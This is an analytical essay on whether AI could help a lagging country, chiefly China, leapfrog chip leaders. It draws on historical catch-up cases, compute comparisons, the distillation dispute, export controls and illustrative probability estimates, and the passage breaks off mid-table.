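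A chip factory built faster would still need machines. In 2022 ASML wanted to raise its output of EUV machines from 40 a year to about 60, and Hofman reports that the hardest part was expanding the capacity of its suppliers, of which it has about 5,000. To speed up production of the whole machine, AI and robots would have to help whichever suppliers were slowest.

Simulation might save the most time in research. If engineers could trust a virtual fab to predict yield, they could try thousands of changes between one batch of wafers and the next. Virtual fabs are not yet that accurate, but each batch could improve the model, and a better model could help engineers learn more from the next batch.

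Forethought also considers how fast production could become in the very long run. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and each fly has a brain, so physics allows some kinds of computing machinery to multiply quickly. Forethought acknowledges that this doesn't clearly mean factories could make general-purpose chips that fast. The example is a reason not to treat today's delays as permanent, but it doesn't show how to shorten them.

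The reply is much stronger over fifteen years than over five. A faster way to build fabs has to be tested on a real fab, and it doesn't help fabs that are already built. A better virtual fab has to be tested over several rounds of wafers before anyone can trust it. So in the first few years, AI would have to work mostly with existing machines.

### What would show that the delays are shrinking?

Faster tape-outs alone would not show that AI is shortening the path from discovery to volume production, because they measure only design. A rise in first-silicon success would be better evidence, especially if it were largest at companies that use AI throughout verification. A drop in the time a fab needs per mask layer, with no loss of output, would also be better evidence. To show faster progress on yield, a fab would have to reach a good yield on a new process with far fewer test wafers than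 it used for the last one.

TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that TSMC's yields improved faster on its 2-nanometre process than on its 3-nanometre process, although the new transistors are more complex. TSMC may have used AI to achieve this, but its engineers also had experience from the earlier process. The company is starting up five 2-nanometre fabs in 2026, which shows that a rich manufacturer can expand quickly by building several fabs at once, even though each one still takes years to build.

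A new lithography machine would be the hardest test. ASML took 13 years to go from its first EUV prototypes to volume production. If China reached volume production in five or six years with the prototype it reportedly finished in 2025, ASML's timetable would no longer be a good guide. Some of that speed would come from ASML having already shown what works, so the most useful evidence about AI would be how many trials the Chinese engineers could skip.

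## Have lagging countries or firms overtaken chip leaders before?

Lagging countries and companies have overtaken chip leaders several times. Japan passed the United States in memory chips around 1980, and South Korea passed Japan in the 1990s. ASML passed Nikon in lithography, and TSMC passed Intel in manufacturing. These challengers took between ten and about thirty years, and none won through a sudden discovery. All of them could buy foreign technology and sell to foreign customers.

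### Why a leader might pass up a better technology

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) offers an economic explanation for such changes. In its model, a country's factories become more productive with experience, quickly at first and then more slowly. Then a new technology appears that is better than the old one for anyone equally experienced with both, but the leader has years of practice with the old technology and none with the new.

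Suppose a worker in the leading country makes 100 units a day with the old technology and would make 80 with the new one. The daily wage is $300 there and $200 in the lagging country.

**cost per unit = daily wage ÷ units per day**

The leader pays $3.00 per unit with the old technology and would pay $3.75 with the new one, so it doesn't switch. The lagging country pays $2.50 with the new technology and can undercut the leader immediately. Practice then raises the lagging country's output to, say, 130 units, while the leader's output with its mature technology reaches only 105. Brezis and colleagues think something like this happened in the 18th century, when the Dutch, who led in shipping and banking, left cotton spinning to the poorer English.

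The model needs four conditions:

- Wages are much higher in the leading country.
- The new technology looks unproductive at first to experienced producers.
- Experience with the old technology is not much use with the new one.
- The new technology eventually becomes much more productive than the old one.

Chipmaking is a poor fit for some of these. Wages matter less in a fab than in a cotton mill, because machines account for so much of the cost. Experience also carries over from one technology to the next. If TSMC replaced silicon with a two-dimensional material, it would still use most of what it knows about cleaning, etching and wiring.

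Another assumption of the model is that what one company learns spreads to the rest of its country but not abroad. A single company therefore has no reason to accept early losses on a new technology, since other companies there would share the benefit. ASML and TSMC are large enough to keep much of what they learn, so they have more reason to start early. ASML invested €6 billion in EUV over 17 years, according to *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, a report by the American think tank ITIF.

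Export controls could have the same effect as the wage gap, though. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it would benefit from a printing method that was better than repeated DUV exposures but worse than EUV. TSMC would have no use for such a method, so China would build up experience with it that Taiwan lacked. China could then take the lead if the method eventually became better than EUV, but export controls would not ensure that it did.

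### The advantages of arriving late

An older theory comes from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who studied how Germany and Russia industrialised after Britain. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) summarises his argument. A latecomer starts from scratch, so it can build the largest and most modern plants while the leader still has its old ones, but it needs special institutions to raise the money. This worked well in steel, where German plants were three to four times as large as new British ones by the 1890s.

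Gerschenkron also noticed that latecomers were slow to make their own machine tools, which required very special skills. Lithography scanners are the machine tools of chipmaking, and China has gained the least ground in them.

Shin argues that chipmakers get less benefit than steelmakers from starting late. Memory chips change generation every three or four years, and everyone has to buy new equipment each time, so the leader is not stuck with an old plant. More generally, Gerschenkron admitted that his theory can't explain why some countries failed, because he derived it from countries that succeeded.

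Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, argue that a latecomer can overtake the leader when a new technology, a change in demand or a change in government policy opens a "window of opportunity". A slump can also open one, because weak companies sell up and entry becomes cheaper. But a latecomer can use a window only if its companies have already spent years building their skills. Without those skills, it stalls partway, as many latecomers have.

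Lee and Malerba's best example of a leapfrog is from television, not chips. Korean electronics companies overtook Japanese ones when television changed from analogue to digital. The Japanese companies dominated analogue television, much as the model of Brezis and colleagues would suggest. However, digital television originated in advanced countries. Korean companies and public laboratories followed the standards negotiations closely and had a compatible set ready when the standard was settled.

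Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017) turned these ideas into a computer simulation in *A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership*. Depending on settings such as the size of the technological disruption and the leader's initial skills, the latecomer won, stalled or shared the lead, or the old leader returned. The theory can fit almost any result, so it is better at explaining past cases than at predicting the next one.

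### Memory chips: from America to Japan to Korea

Japanese companies had been trying to catch up in semiconductors since the 1950s. They licensed American patents and bought American machines, and in 1976 the government and five computer companies began a four-year joint project on chip manufacturing. Around 1980, Japan took the lead in DRAM, the main working memory of computers. DRAM was an American invention, but Japanese companies became better at manufacturing it. According to Asterisk, they did this through process improvements that cut defect rates and waste. American computer makers bought the Japanese chips because they failed less often.

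Samsung entered the DRAM business in 1983 with a design licensed from the American company Micron. It bought its equipment abroad and hired engineers who had worked in the United States. Its target was unusually clear, because each new generation of DRAM held four times as much data as the last. At one stage Samsung developed two generations at once to save time. It also kept investing through slumps and moved early to 200 mm wafers, which have 78 percent more area than the 150 mm wafers then in common use.

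Samsung had the best DRAM technology from 1992, according to *Creating First-Mover Advantages* (Shin and Jang, 2005), and became the largest memory maker in 1993. South Korea as a whole passed Japan in 1999. A 1986 trade agreement between Japan and the United States also helped by setting a minimum price for Japanese memory chips.

Shin found that Japan and Korea went through every stage of the technology that the leader had, but in less time, and then did better at mass production. He considers skill at mass production more important than inventing new products. In the 2000s, for example, Toshiba developed new generations of flash memory sooner than Samsung, but Samsung was quicker to produce them in volume and became the market leader. A country whose AI system discovered a better memory chip would be in Toshiba's position, and could still lose out to a rival that mass-produced the chip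 sooner.

Shin also points out that leadership changed in memory, which takes the most capital and the least design work, but not in processors or other design-intensive chips. American companies still led in those as of 2015. This weakens the case for AI-driven leapfrogging, because AI helps most with design, and latecomers have done best in the chips that need the least of it.

### ASML and Nikon

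The Dutch companies Philips and ASM International founded ASML in 1984, when Japanese companies were taking over the lithography market. ASML passed Nikon in sales in the early 2000s. One reason was its two-stage scanner, which saved time by measuring one wafer while exposing another.

Immersion then extended ASML's lead. The industry had planned to replace 193-nanometre light with 157-nanometre light, which would have required new lenses and materials. In 2002 Burn-Jeng Lin, an engineer at TSMC, argued instead for immersion, which meant passing 193-nanometre light through a layer of water. The water shortens the wavelength by a factor of 1.44, to about 134 nanometres, so it would print finer patterns than the 157-nanometre light. ASML built a prototype within about a year, and chipmakers were using immersion machines in production before the end of the decade.

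Of these cases, immersion lithography comes closest to a breakthrough idea that quickly changed the industry. It could spread within a few years because it improved a machine that already worked. Microscope makers had used the principle since the 19th century. Immersion lithography also came from a leading chipmaker that could test it. Nikon soon sold immersion machines too, but ASML did better, partly because it had moved first and its machines were faster.

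EUV pushed Nikon out of the most advanced lithography altogether, but that took much longer. ASML relied on German and American suppliers and joined the American research partnership on EUV in 1999, while objections in Washington kept Nikon out. In this case, the company that had restricted access and lost was the established leader.

### TSMC and Intel

TSMC started in 1987 with money from the Taiwanese government and technology from Philips. Its new business model was to make chips for other companies and sell none of its own, so designers could trust it with their plans. Intel was an early customer.

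TSMC was ahead of Intel by 2018, when it began volume production of its 7-nanometre chips. Intel had planned a process of similar density, which it called 10 nanometres, for about 2016 but did not ship it in volume until 2019. TSMC had received huge orders for smartphone chips and had many different designs to learn from. Intel had also tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in one generation, which proved too ambitious.

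TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, as SMIC does now. This precedent is somewhat encouraging for China, because it shows that good engineers can get high yields from DUV at that density. But TSMC adopted EUV a year later and has relied on it for every finer node since. TSMC also depended on Intel's mistakes to overtake it, and a challenger cannot plan for those.

### Attempts that failed

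In 1967 the Soviet Union decided to build a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360, which had come out three years earlier. Soviet engineers had capable designs of their own, but IBM's customers had written far more software, and a compatible machine could run it. The first Soviet copies went into production in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced its successor, System/370.

While Soviet engineers copied Western technology, Western firms kept improving it. Copying also drew money and people away from Soviet designs, although those would have needed better chips too. Western export controls limited access to chipmaking equipment, and the Soviet Union had no large consumer electronics market to give its factories practice. Historians disagree about how much harm each of these factors did. The Soviet Union never caught up, and it is the best-known case of chipmaking under strict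 export controls.

Japan tried a more radical approach in 1982 with its Fifth Generation project. The government paid to develop what it hoped would be the next kind of computer, a parallel machine for AI programs that reasoned by logic. Unlike the Soviet engineers, the Japanese researchers had access to the best technology of the time, and they built working machines. But ordinary computers improved so fast in the meantime that there was little reason to buy the new ones.

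Taiwan's DRAM makers also had access to foreign technology. Lin explains in *The memory industry (3)* that from the mid-1990s most of them offered foreign partners production capacity in exchange for licences, which left them partly under the partners' control. Most later sold out or left the mainstream DRAM business after heavy losses. According to Asterisk, China's state-led chip projects from the 1980s and 1990s suffered so many delays that their factories were obsolete almost as soon as they opened.

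### Rapidus, an attempt under way

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, although Japan's own companies had stopped at around 40 nanometres. Rapidus is trying to do in about five years what took TSMC three decades. It has a licence from IBM and EUV machines from ASML. By June 2026 the Japanese government had provided 2.6 trillion yen, or roughly $15 billion, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026).

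Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025 and had working transistors by July. But *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) described difficulties in combining those transistors into SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. A typical SRAM cell has six transistors, and an AI chip can contain hundreds of millions of these cells, so occasional good transistors are not enough. Rapidus reportedly missed a summer target for working SRAM.

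On 13 November 2026, Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, still expected mass production to begin between late 2027 and early 2028 (DIGITIMES, *Rapidus社長明確表態 2奈米晶片最快2027年底量產*, 2026). *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three weeks later the company kept that date for standard chips, for products such as cars and robots, but delayed chips for AI data centres to the financial year starting in April 2028, or later. TSMC began stable mass production of 2-nanometre chips in the summer of 2026, so Rapidus's AI chips will be nearly two years behind at best.

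A Rapidus spokesperson blamed the delay in mass production on the rapid progress of AI, which keeps raising customers' requirements (凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026)). That explanation is convenient for the company, given the SRAM trouble, but plausible. AI can speed up a latecomer's research without bringing it closer to its goal if AI also raises the standard its chips have to meet.

Rapidus also needs orders to learn from. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that in July the company had 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume. Rapidus hopes to attract smaller customers by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches, which should deliver finished chips sooner. If it reaches good yields by 2028, it will have shown that a newcomer can skip many generations of manufacturing, though with access to nearly every tool and licence that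 export controls deny to China.

### What did the winners have in common?

| Challenger | Leader | Main advantage | Access to foreign technology | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, memory | United States | Fewer defects | Open | About 25 years |
| Samsung, memory | Japanese companies | Faster mass production | Open | 10 years |
| ASML | Nikon | Faster scanners, then immersion and EUV | Open | Under 20 years |
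| TSMC | Intel | Foundry model and steady improvement | Open | 31 years |
| Soviet Union, computers | IBM | None, a copy | Restricted | Never |
| Japan, Fifth Generation | American computer makers | New kind of computer | Open | Never |
| Taiwan, memory | Korean and other companies | None lasting | Open, through licences | Never |
| Rapidus | TSMC | Quick delivery | Open | Undecided |

All four successful challengers had open access to foreign tools, suppliers and customers. None depended on a sudden discovery, though immersion lithography helped ASML a good deal. Access was not enough by itself, since the Fifth Generation project and Taiwan's memory makers had it too. The winners also had patient investors and years of practice, and they faced leaders that responded slowly or made mistakes.

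Open access probably helped cause these successes, since a licence gave Samsung a working design to start from, and demanding customers told Japanese and Taiwanese manufacturers what was wrong with their chips. In a talk quoted by Asterisk, University of Toronto professor Jun Zhang also said that overtaking the leaders requires learning from them.

### How closely does China resemble them?

Export controls limit what China can buy, as they did for the Soviet Union, but in most other ways China today is more like Japan or Korea. Its chip companies learned from foreign suppliers and customers for decades before the controls, and SMIC still runs many foreign DUV machines. Lee and Malerba argue that this long accumulation of skill is necessary for taking the lead. China meets that condition better than the Soviet Union did. It also has competing companies and a huge electronics industry.

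The export controls also create a window of opportunity. In Lee and Malerba's examples, the latecomer's government protects its companies by putting foreign ones at a disadvantage in the home market. The US controls have partly done this for China. Chinese AI companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips have to buy Huawei's and help fix them, which gives Huawei money and experience.

But when Japan and Korea were catching up, American companies did more than buy their chips. They also licensed technology to both countries and trained many of their engineers. No country at the frontier now does this for China. Chinese customers can report a fault in a Huawei chip, but they can't tell SMIC how TSMC would have avoided it.

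These cases are too few to show that a country under controls must fail. Even if such a country had a 30 percent chance of overtaking the leader at each attempt, it would fail twice in a row about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and the table contains only one attempt by such a country. The cases are also famous ones, and a different selection would change the count. Nikon itself overtook GCA, an American pioneer, in the 1980s, and many small companies that tried to pass a leader and failed have left little record.

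"Overtake" means different things in different cases. Shin measures leadership by market share because technical leadership is hard to determine, while TSMC overtook Intel in technology. The cases are also connected, because Japan's success led to the trade agreement that helped Samsung.

It is easy to read too much into a trend. In 1993, Brezis and colleagues wrote that Japan might be overtaking the United States economically. But Japan's share of the world chip market had already peaked at 52 percent in 1988, and it later fell to 7 percent, according to ITIF.

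None of these challengers had AI that could do research. They learned chipmaking from other people and from their own mistakes. If AI could work out most of what Samsung got from a licence and experienced engineers, a country could do without some of the access that earlier winners needed. It would still have to learn from mistakes on its own wafers, which took up much of Japan's and Korea's time.

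## Would the lagging country have the AI to do it first?

Before 2030, a lagging country probably won't have the AI to make a hardware breakthrough first. American companies have the best AI models and most of the chips to run them, and the United States and its allies have the fabs and machines that an AI would have to learn from. A lagging country can copy much of this AI within a year or so, which helps it catch up. But to make a breakthrough first, it would have to achieve more than the leading countries with less AI.

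### More chips, more AI workers

Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND suggests thinking of AI systems as virtual employees. He argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that a country's compute determines how many of them it can put to work. He said the United States had roughly ten times as much compute as China, and therefore ten times as many AI workers for drug discovery, industrial robots or AI research. His chart shows the United States with 77 percent of the world's compute and China with 12 percent, a ratio of about six, and Epoch AI's more recent shares imply a ratio of seven.

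The argument holds even if both countries have equally good models. A country with few chips can set aside enough to train one excellent model, since American companies use only a fraction of their compute for that. Running many copies of the model and testing many ideas at once takes far more compute. If China stole the weights of the best American model (the numbers it learned in training), its AI workers would be as good as America's, but America would still have six or seven times as many.

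A lagging country may still have enough AI to make a hardware breakthrough. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matched human experts, a company with a tenth of OpenAI's compute could do the work of 200,000 to 20 million human researchers. The biggest chip design firms employ tens of thousands of people. The lagging country would then have plenty of AI engineers, but it would be at a disadvantage because the leader would have more.

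### The case in "Why America Wins"

"Why America Wins", an essay by the AI Futures Project, makes a more detailed argument. It explains why, in the group's AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028 despite trying to steal American methods and model weights.

The essay estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, and it expects these shares to hold through 2027. Export controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spend about a quarter as much on chips as American companies do. Because an AI project can use only the chips it controls, the essay compares the largest project on each side. It assumes that China merges two thirds of its chips into one national project with 10 percent of the world's compute,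 while the largest American company has 15 to 20 percent. The leading American project would then have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, even if the United States merged almost none of its chips.

The forecast of national shares has been accurate so far, though it may have overestimated China's share, which Epoch AI now puts at about 10 percent. China's AI companies were also still competing with one another in November 2026. The gap between the countries' leading companies is therefore probably wider than the essay assumes.

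The essay is less convincing about talent. It accepts that China might come to have two to four times as much research talent, but says this would barely matter. In the group's model, a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, make AI research only 25 times as fast if compute stays the same. If returns diminish at a constant rate, then

**1,000^0.47 ≈ 25,**

and four times the talent would make research 4^0.47 ≈ 1.9 times as fast. That is enough to cancel a compute lead of 1.5 to 2. Human talent will matter less once AI does most of the research, but the same arithmetic then reduces the value of having more AI workers. Ten times as many would make research only about three times as fast (10^0.47 ≈ 3).

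### Who has the fabs and the data?

In chip research, extra AI workers might be worth even less. Suppose thinking cannot replace experiments, so the harmonic mean from earlier applies. If the lagging country increases its thinking tenfold and the leader a hundredfold, total research input rises 1.82-fold for the lagging country and 1.98-fold for the leader. With ten times as much AI, the leader would have only 9 percent more research input.

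The leading country and its partners are also better placed to run experiments, so the lagging country is at a disadvantage whether progress is limited more by thinking or by experiments. TSMC learns from wafers it makes with EUV, on processes that no Chinese fab can run, and ASML has years of records from its machines. An AI trained on SMIC's data could become very good at DUV, but it would have little data from which to learn EUV production.

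The leader's side is made up of separate organisations, though, and American AI companies cannot simply read TSMC's yield data. Forethought expects the owners of the chip supply chain to have considerable indirect power over AI-driven progress in chips, and many of them are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A government that made its AI companies, chip designers and fabs pool their records might achieve more, even with worse data. Beijing's AI4Chip plan, which includes shared datasets, is a small step in that direction.

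### How companies with less compute keep up

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI), combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with less compute stay close to the frontier. They can find better methods themselves, copy other companies' methods, or train on the answers of stronger models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps their richer competitors.

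Finding better methods is the only one of the three that could put the lagging country in front. A shortage of chips encourages bold ideas for saving compute, and DeepSeek has had several. But testing ideas takes compute, and AI companies spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Most of the major advances, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

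Competitors can copy AI advances quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because competitors try harder once they know that something is possible. However, even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile.

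Training on a stronger model's answers, usually called distillation, probably helps most. A developer asks the stronger model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains a smaller model to produce similar ones. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 72.6 percent on a difficult mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of skills, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

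The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill. On one set of mathematics problems, distillation cut initial training compute by a factor of at least a hundred. For chip work, a lagging country could do without a model that was good at everything if it had one that was excellent at circuit design or etching recipes.

But it would need a teacher model with that skill, and the best ones may not be available, because a company whose AI could redesign a chip factory would have good reason not to sell access to it. Distilled models also tend to do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. And a model usually has to learn by its own trial and error too, which takes many hours with design software in chip design and experiments on wafers in manufacturing.

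### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that since late 2024 they had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the main American models, using resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it made their development much faster and cheaper.

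China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson called distillation a common, neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. American companies do borrow from Chinese ones. Hsiao reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download.

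Chinese developers almost certainly use distillation widely. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, many of which openly describe the practice. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

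It is less clear that distillation is the core of Chinese AI. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The agencies' account is also inconsistent in places. They say DeepSeek did the distillation for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

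Distillation is also getting harder. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised American companies to share information about suspicious users and to alter the answers those users receive, which would spoil the answers as training data. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said better safeguards had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5.

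This leakage helps a lagging country catch up, but it would also make a lead hard to keep. If a Chinese AI model became the best at designing chips and its developer published the weights, Nvidia could download them the same day.

### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies also rent American chips in foreign data centres. These chips may supply about a third of the compute that Chinese companies can use, according to the estimates given earlier.

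A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 should prevent companies from using remote access to get around restrictions on shipping chips, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

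Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked data centres, because the rule adds their compute together. Operators that already provide more than the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

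Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times. The US rule could also delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until 2027. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. The forecasts for Moonshot and Z.AI come from unnamed sources, and nobody yet knows how strictly the United States will enforce the rule. Chinese companies can also adapt by using compute more efficiently. Z.AI says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion.

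### Could a smaller amount of AI be enough?

A lagging country could concentrate its AI on chips while the leader uses most of its AI for other things. If the United States, with seven times China's compute, devoted 2 percent of its AI work to chip research, China could match that by devoting 14 percent. Forethought expects anyone who wants fast AI progress to start with software, where the gains come soonest, and turn to chips as those gains run out. The leader might therefore neglect chips for a while.

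The leading country probably wouldn't neglect chip research for long. Nvidia, Synopsys and Lam Research already use AI on chips for commercial reasons, whatever the AI companies do. Progress in software also makes AI better at chip research, so an American company that worked on software first could return to chips with many more capable AI workers. And if the leader noticed what the lagging country was doing, it could move compute to chip research much faster than anyone can build a fab.

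Luck gives the lagging country a better chance than its resources suggest. Suppose each country's AI would take two years on average to find a certain breakthrough, with the same chance of success every month, and the leader starts nine months earlier. The lagging country's chance of finding it first is

**e^(−0.75 ÷ 2) × ½ ≈ 0.34.**

The first factor is the 69 percent chance that the leader finds nothing in its first nine months. After that, the two countries have equal chances. If the lagging country searches only a third as fast, its chance of making the discovery first falls to 17 percent. These numbers are hypothetical and cover only the discovery, but they show that a lead of a few months isn't decisive when the search takes years.

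A lagging country also gains more from rediscovering what others know than the leader does from looking for something new. CXMT's engineers know that a yield of about 70 percent is possible for high-bandwidth memory because SK Hynix has reportedly achieved it. An AI searching for the right settings can use clues from papers, patents and finished chips. SK Hynix has fewer clues for improving its next generation and no guarantee that a solution exists.

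The growth equation from earlier gives a rough estimate of this advantage. In that equation, as the technology level A rises, the percentage growth from the same research effort falls in proportion to A^β. Huawei's chips do about a seventh as much arithmetic as Nvidia's. With β at 0.4, Huawei could improve at the same percentage rate as Nvidia with 46 percent of the research effort (7^0.4 ≈ 2.2). With β at 2, it would need 2 percent (7^2 = 49). Copying would reduce the effort further. But the advantage shrinks as the lagging country catches up and disappears once the two are level, so it can bring a country up to the frontier but not past it.

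### Which countries would each feedback loop favour?

The lagging country's prospects also depend on which of the three loops drives progress. Forethought expects more countries to matter as each loop joins the ones before it:

| What AI improves | Who would have control | Countries likely to be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of AI chips and algorithms | United States |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with influence from the chip supply chain | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands |
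| Software, chip technology and chip production | The same groups, plus much of heavy industry | All of these, plus China and the Gulf states |

China's chances are best in the last row, because it has a strong industrial base and can build quickly. Once AI and robots can build factories and the machines inside them, progress depends on mines, power stations and building permits as well as chips and algorithms. Forethought thinks authoritarian countries might generally have an advantage over democracies here.

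Chip production probably comes last, so if software improved very quickly, one country or even one company could pull far ahead before the factories mattered. If the gains from software ran out early, the ability to build would matter more. The AI Futures Project also concludes that slower AI progress would favour China. If the period of very rapid progress comes in the 2030s instead of 2027 or 2028, it expects China to be in a strong position, with plenty of electricity and perhaps large numbers of its own chips. It thinks strict controls on chipmaking equipment could delay Chinese independence in chips until the late 2030s.

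This is the best reply to the claim that the leader will always have more AI, but it depends more on manufacturing than on a breakthrough. In the last row, a country could come out ahead by making ordinary chips in enormous numbers.

### Catching up with a frontier that moves

AI could help a lagging country match the chips of 2026 while the leader moves further ahead. Even without a breakthrough, Epoch AI's optimistic forecast puts Huawei's output in 2030 at about half of Nvidia's in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. If AI then doubled Huawei's 2030 output and tripled Nvidia's, Huawei would match Nvidia's 2026 output but trail Nvidia in 2030 by more than it would have without AI.

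The same confusion arises with AI models, because people usually measure the gap in months. A constant lag in months becomes a much larger gap in performance when AI starts to accelerate research. If performance doubles every year, a country nine months behind has about 60 percent of the leader's performance. If it doubles every three months, the same country has an eighth.

Epoch AI found that the gap between American and Chinese models had not changed much by April 2026. It warned that leading companies could widen the gap by using more of the best AI for their own research, even if the compute gap stayed the same. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, had already said the gap might be growing. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is less certain after that, because smuggling, export controls and China's own chip production are hard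 to predict.

For some chipmaking work, an older model may be good enough. A Chinese fab that used last year's AI to find the cause of its defects would get more working chips, even if TSMC had a better model. But to find a new kind of chip before the leader does, a lagging country would need to be ahead in something else, such as data from its own factories or years of work on a technology the leader had ignored.

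## How likely is a leapfrog, and what would follow from one?

An AI-driven leapfrog by 2035 is unlikely, with perhaps a 1 to 5 percent chance. A leapfrog would have large consequences, because export controls and most plans for governing powerful AI depend on AI chips being hard to make. A discovery that made the chips easy to make would weaken those plans even if the leading country copied it and stayed ahead.

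### What do forecasters expect?

No published forecast seems to give a probability for an AI-driven leapfrog in chips. The closest forecasts cover China's progress in lithography, and they differ by years.

The earliest dates come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*, 51 forecasters gave this an 87 percent chance of happening before 2033. The median date in *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) was November 2027, though a single prototype might be enough to count. These forecasts also change a good deal. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab achieve volume production at &lt;N nm nodes* (2023) has shown both 90 and 75 percent for 3-nanometre chips before 2030.

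AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts large-scale use of Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. One method compares China's 2025 prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips with EUV 12 to 14 years after those machines shipped, which gives 2037 to 2039 for China. The other counts 23 years from the start of an industry's development effort to volume production. China's effort began in 2015 or 2021, depending on how its start is defined, which gives 2038 or 2044.

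If China could go twice as fast as ASML did, the 12 to 14 years would become six or seven, and production would start in 2031 or 2032. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether China can halve ASML's time. AI Futures Project thinks China could save time by skipping ASML's dead ends and hiring its former staff, but lose time because Chinese suppliers and fabs have less experience. It calls the effect of AI a large source of uncertainty and does not quantify it.

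All of these forecasts are about catching up. TSMC was using EUV in volume in 2019, so a Chinese fab that did the same in 2032 would reach that point 13 years after TSMC.

### How do the conditions combine?

Four things have to happen for a lagging country to add more AI compute in a year than the leader by the end of 2035, mainly because of technology that AI helped to find. The percentages here are illustrative guesses, and each assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

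- **AI finds a large enough improvement (50 percent).** Chips have plenty of room to improve, but most of AI's published gains in circuit design are 10 percent or less.
- **The lagging country can manufacture it (40 percent).** China could probably make a new design on a process it already runs. A new kind of device or machine would be much harder.
- **Volume production arrives in time (40 percent).** A new design can take two or three years and a new lithography method can take decades.
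- **The leader does not match it (20 percent).** Nvidia and TSMC could copy most improvements within a few years.

The chance of all four is

**0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.016,**

or 1.6 percent. This treats the conditions as independent, but AI good enough to find the improvement might also speed up its manufacture.

Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that AI becomes far more capable by the early 2030s. For each guess, the table gives one estimate if that happens and another if it doesn't, and their weighted average equals the original guess.

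| Condition | Ordinary AI progress (75% likely) | Far more capable AI (25% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds the improvement | 35% | 95% | 50% |
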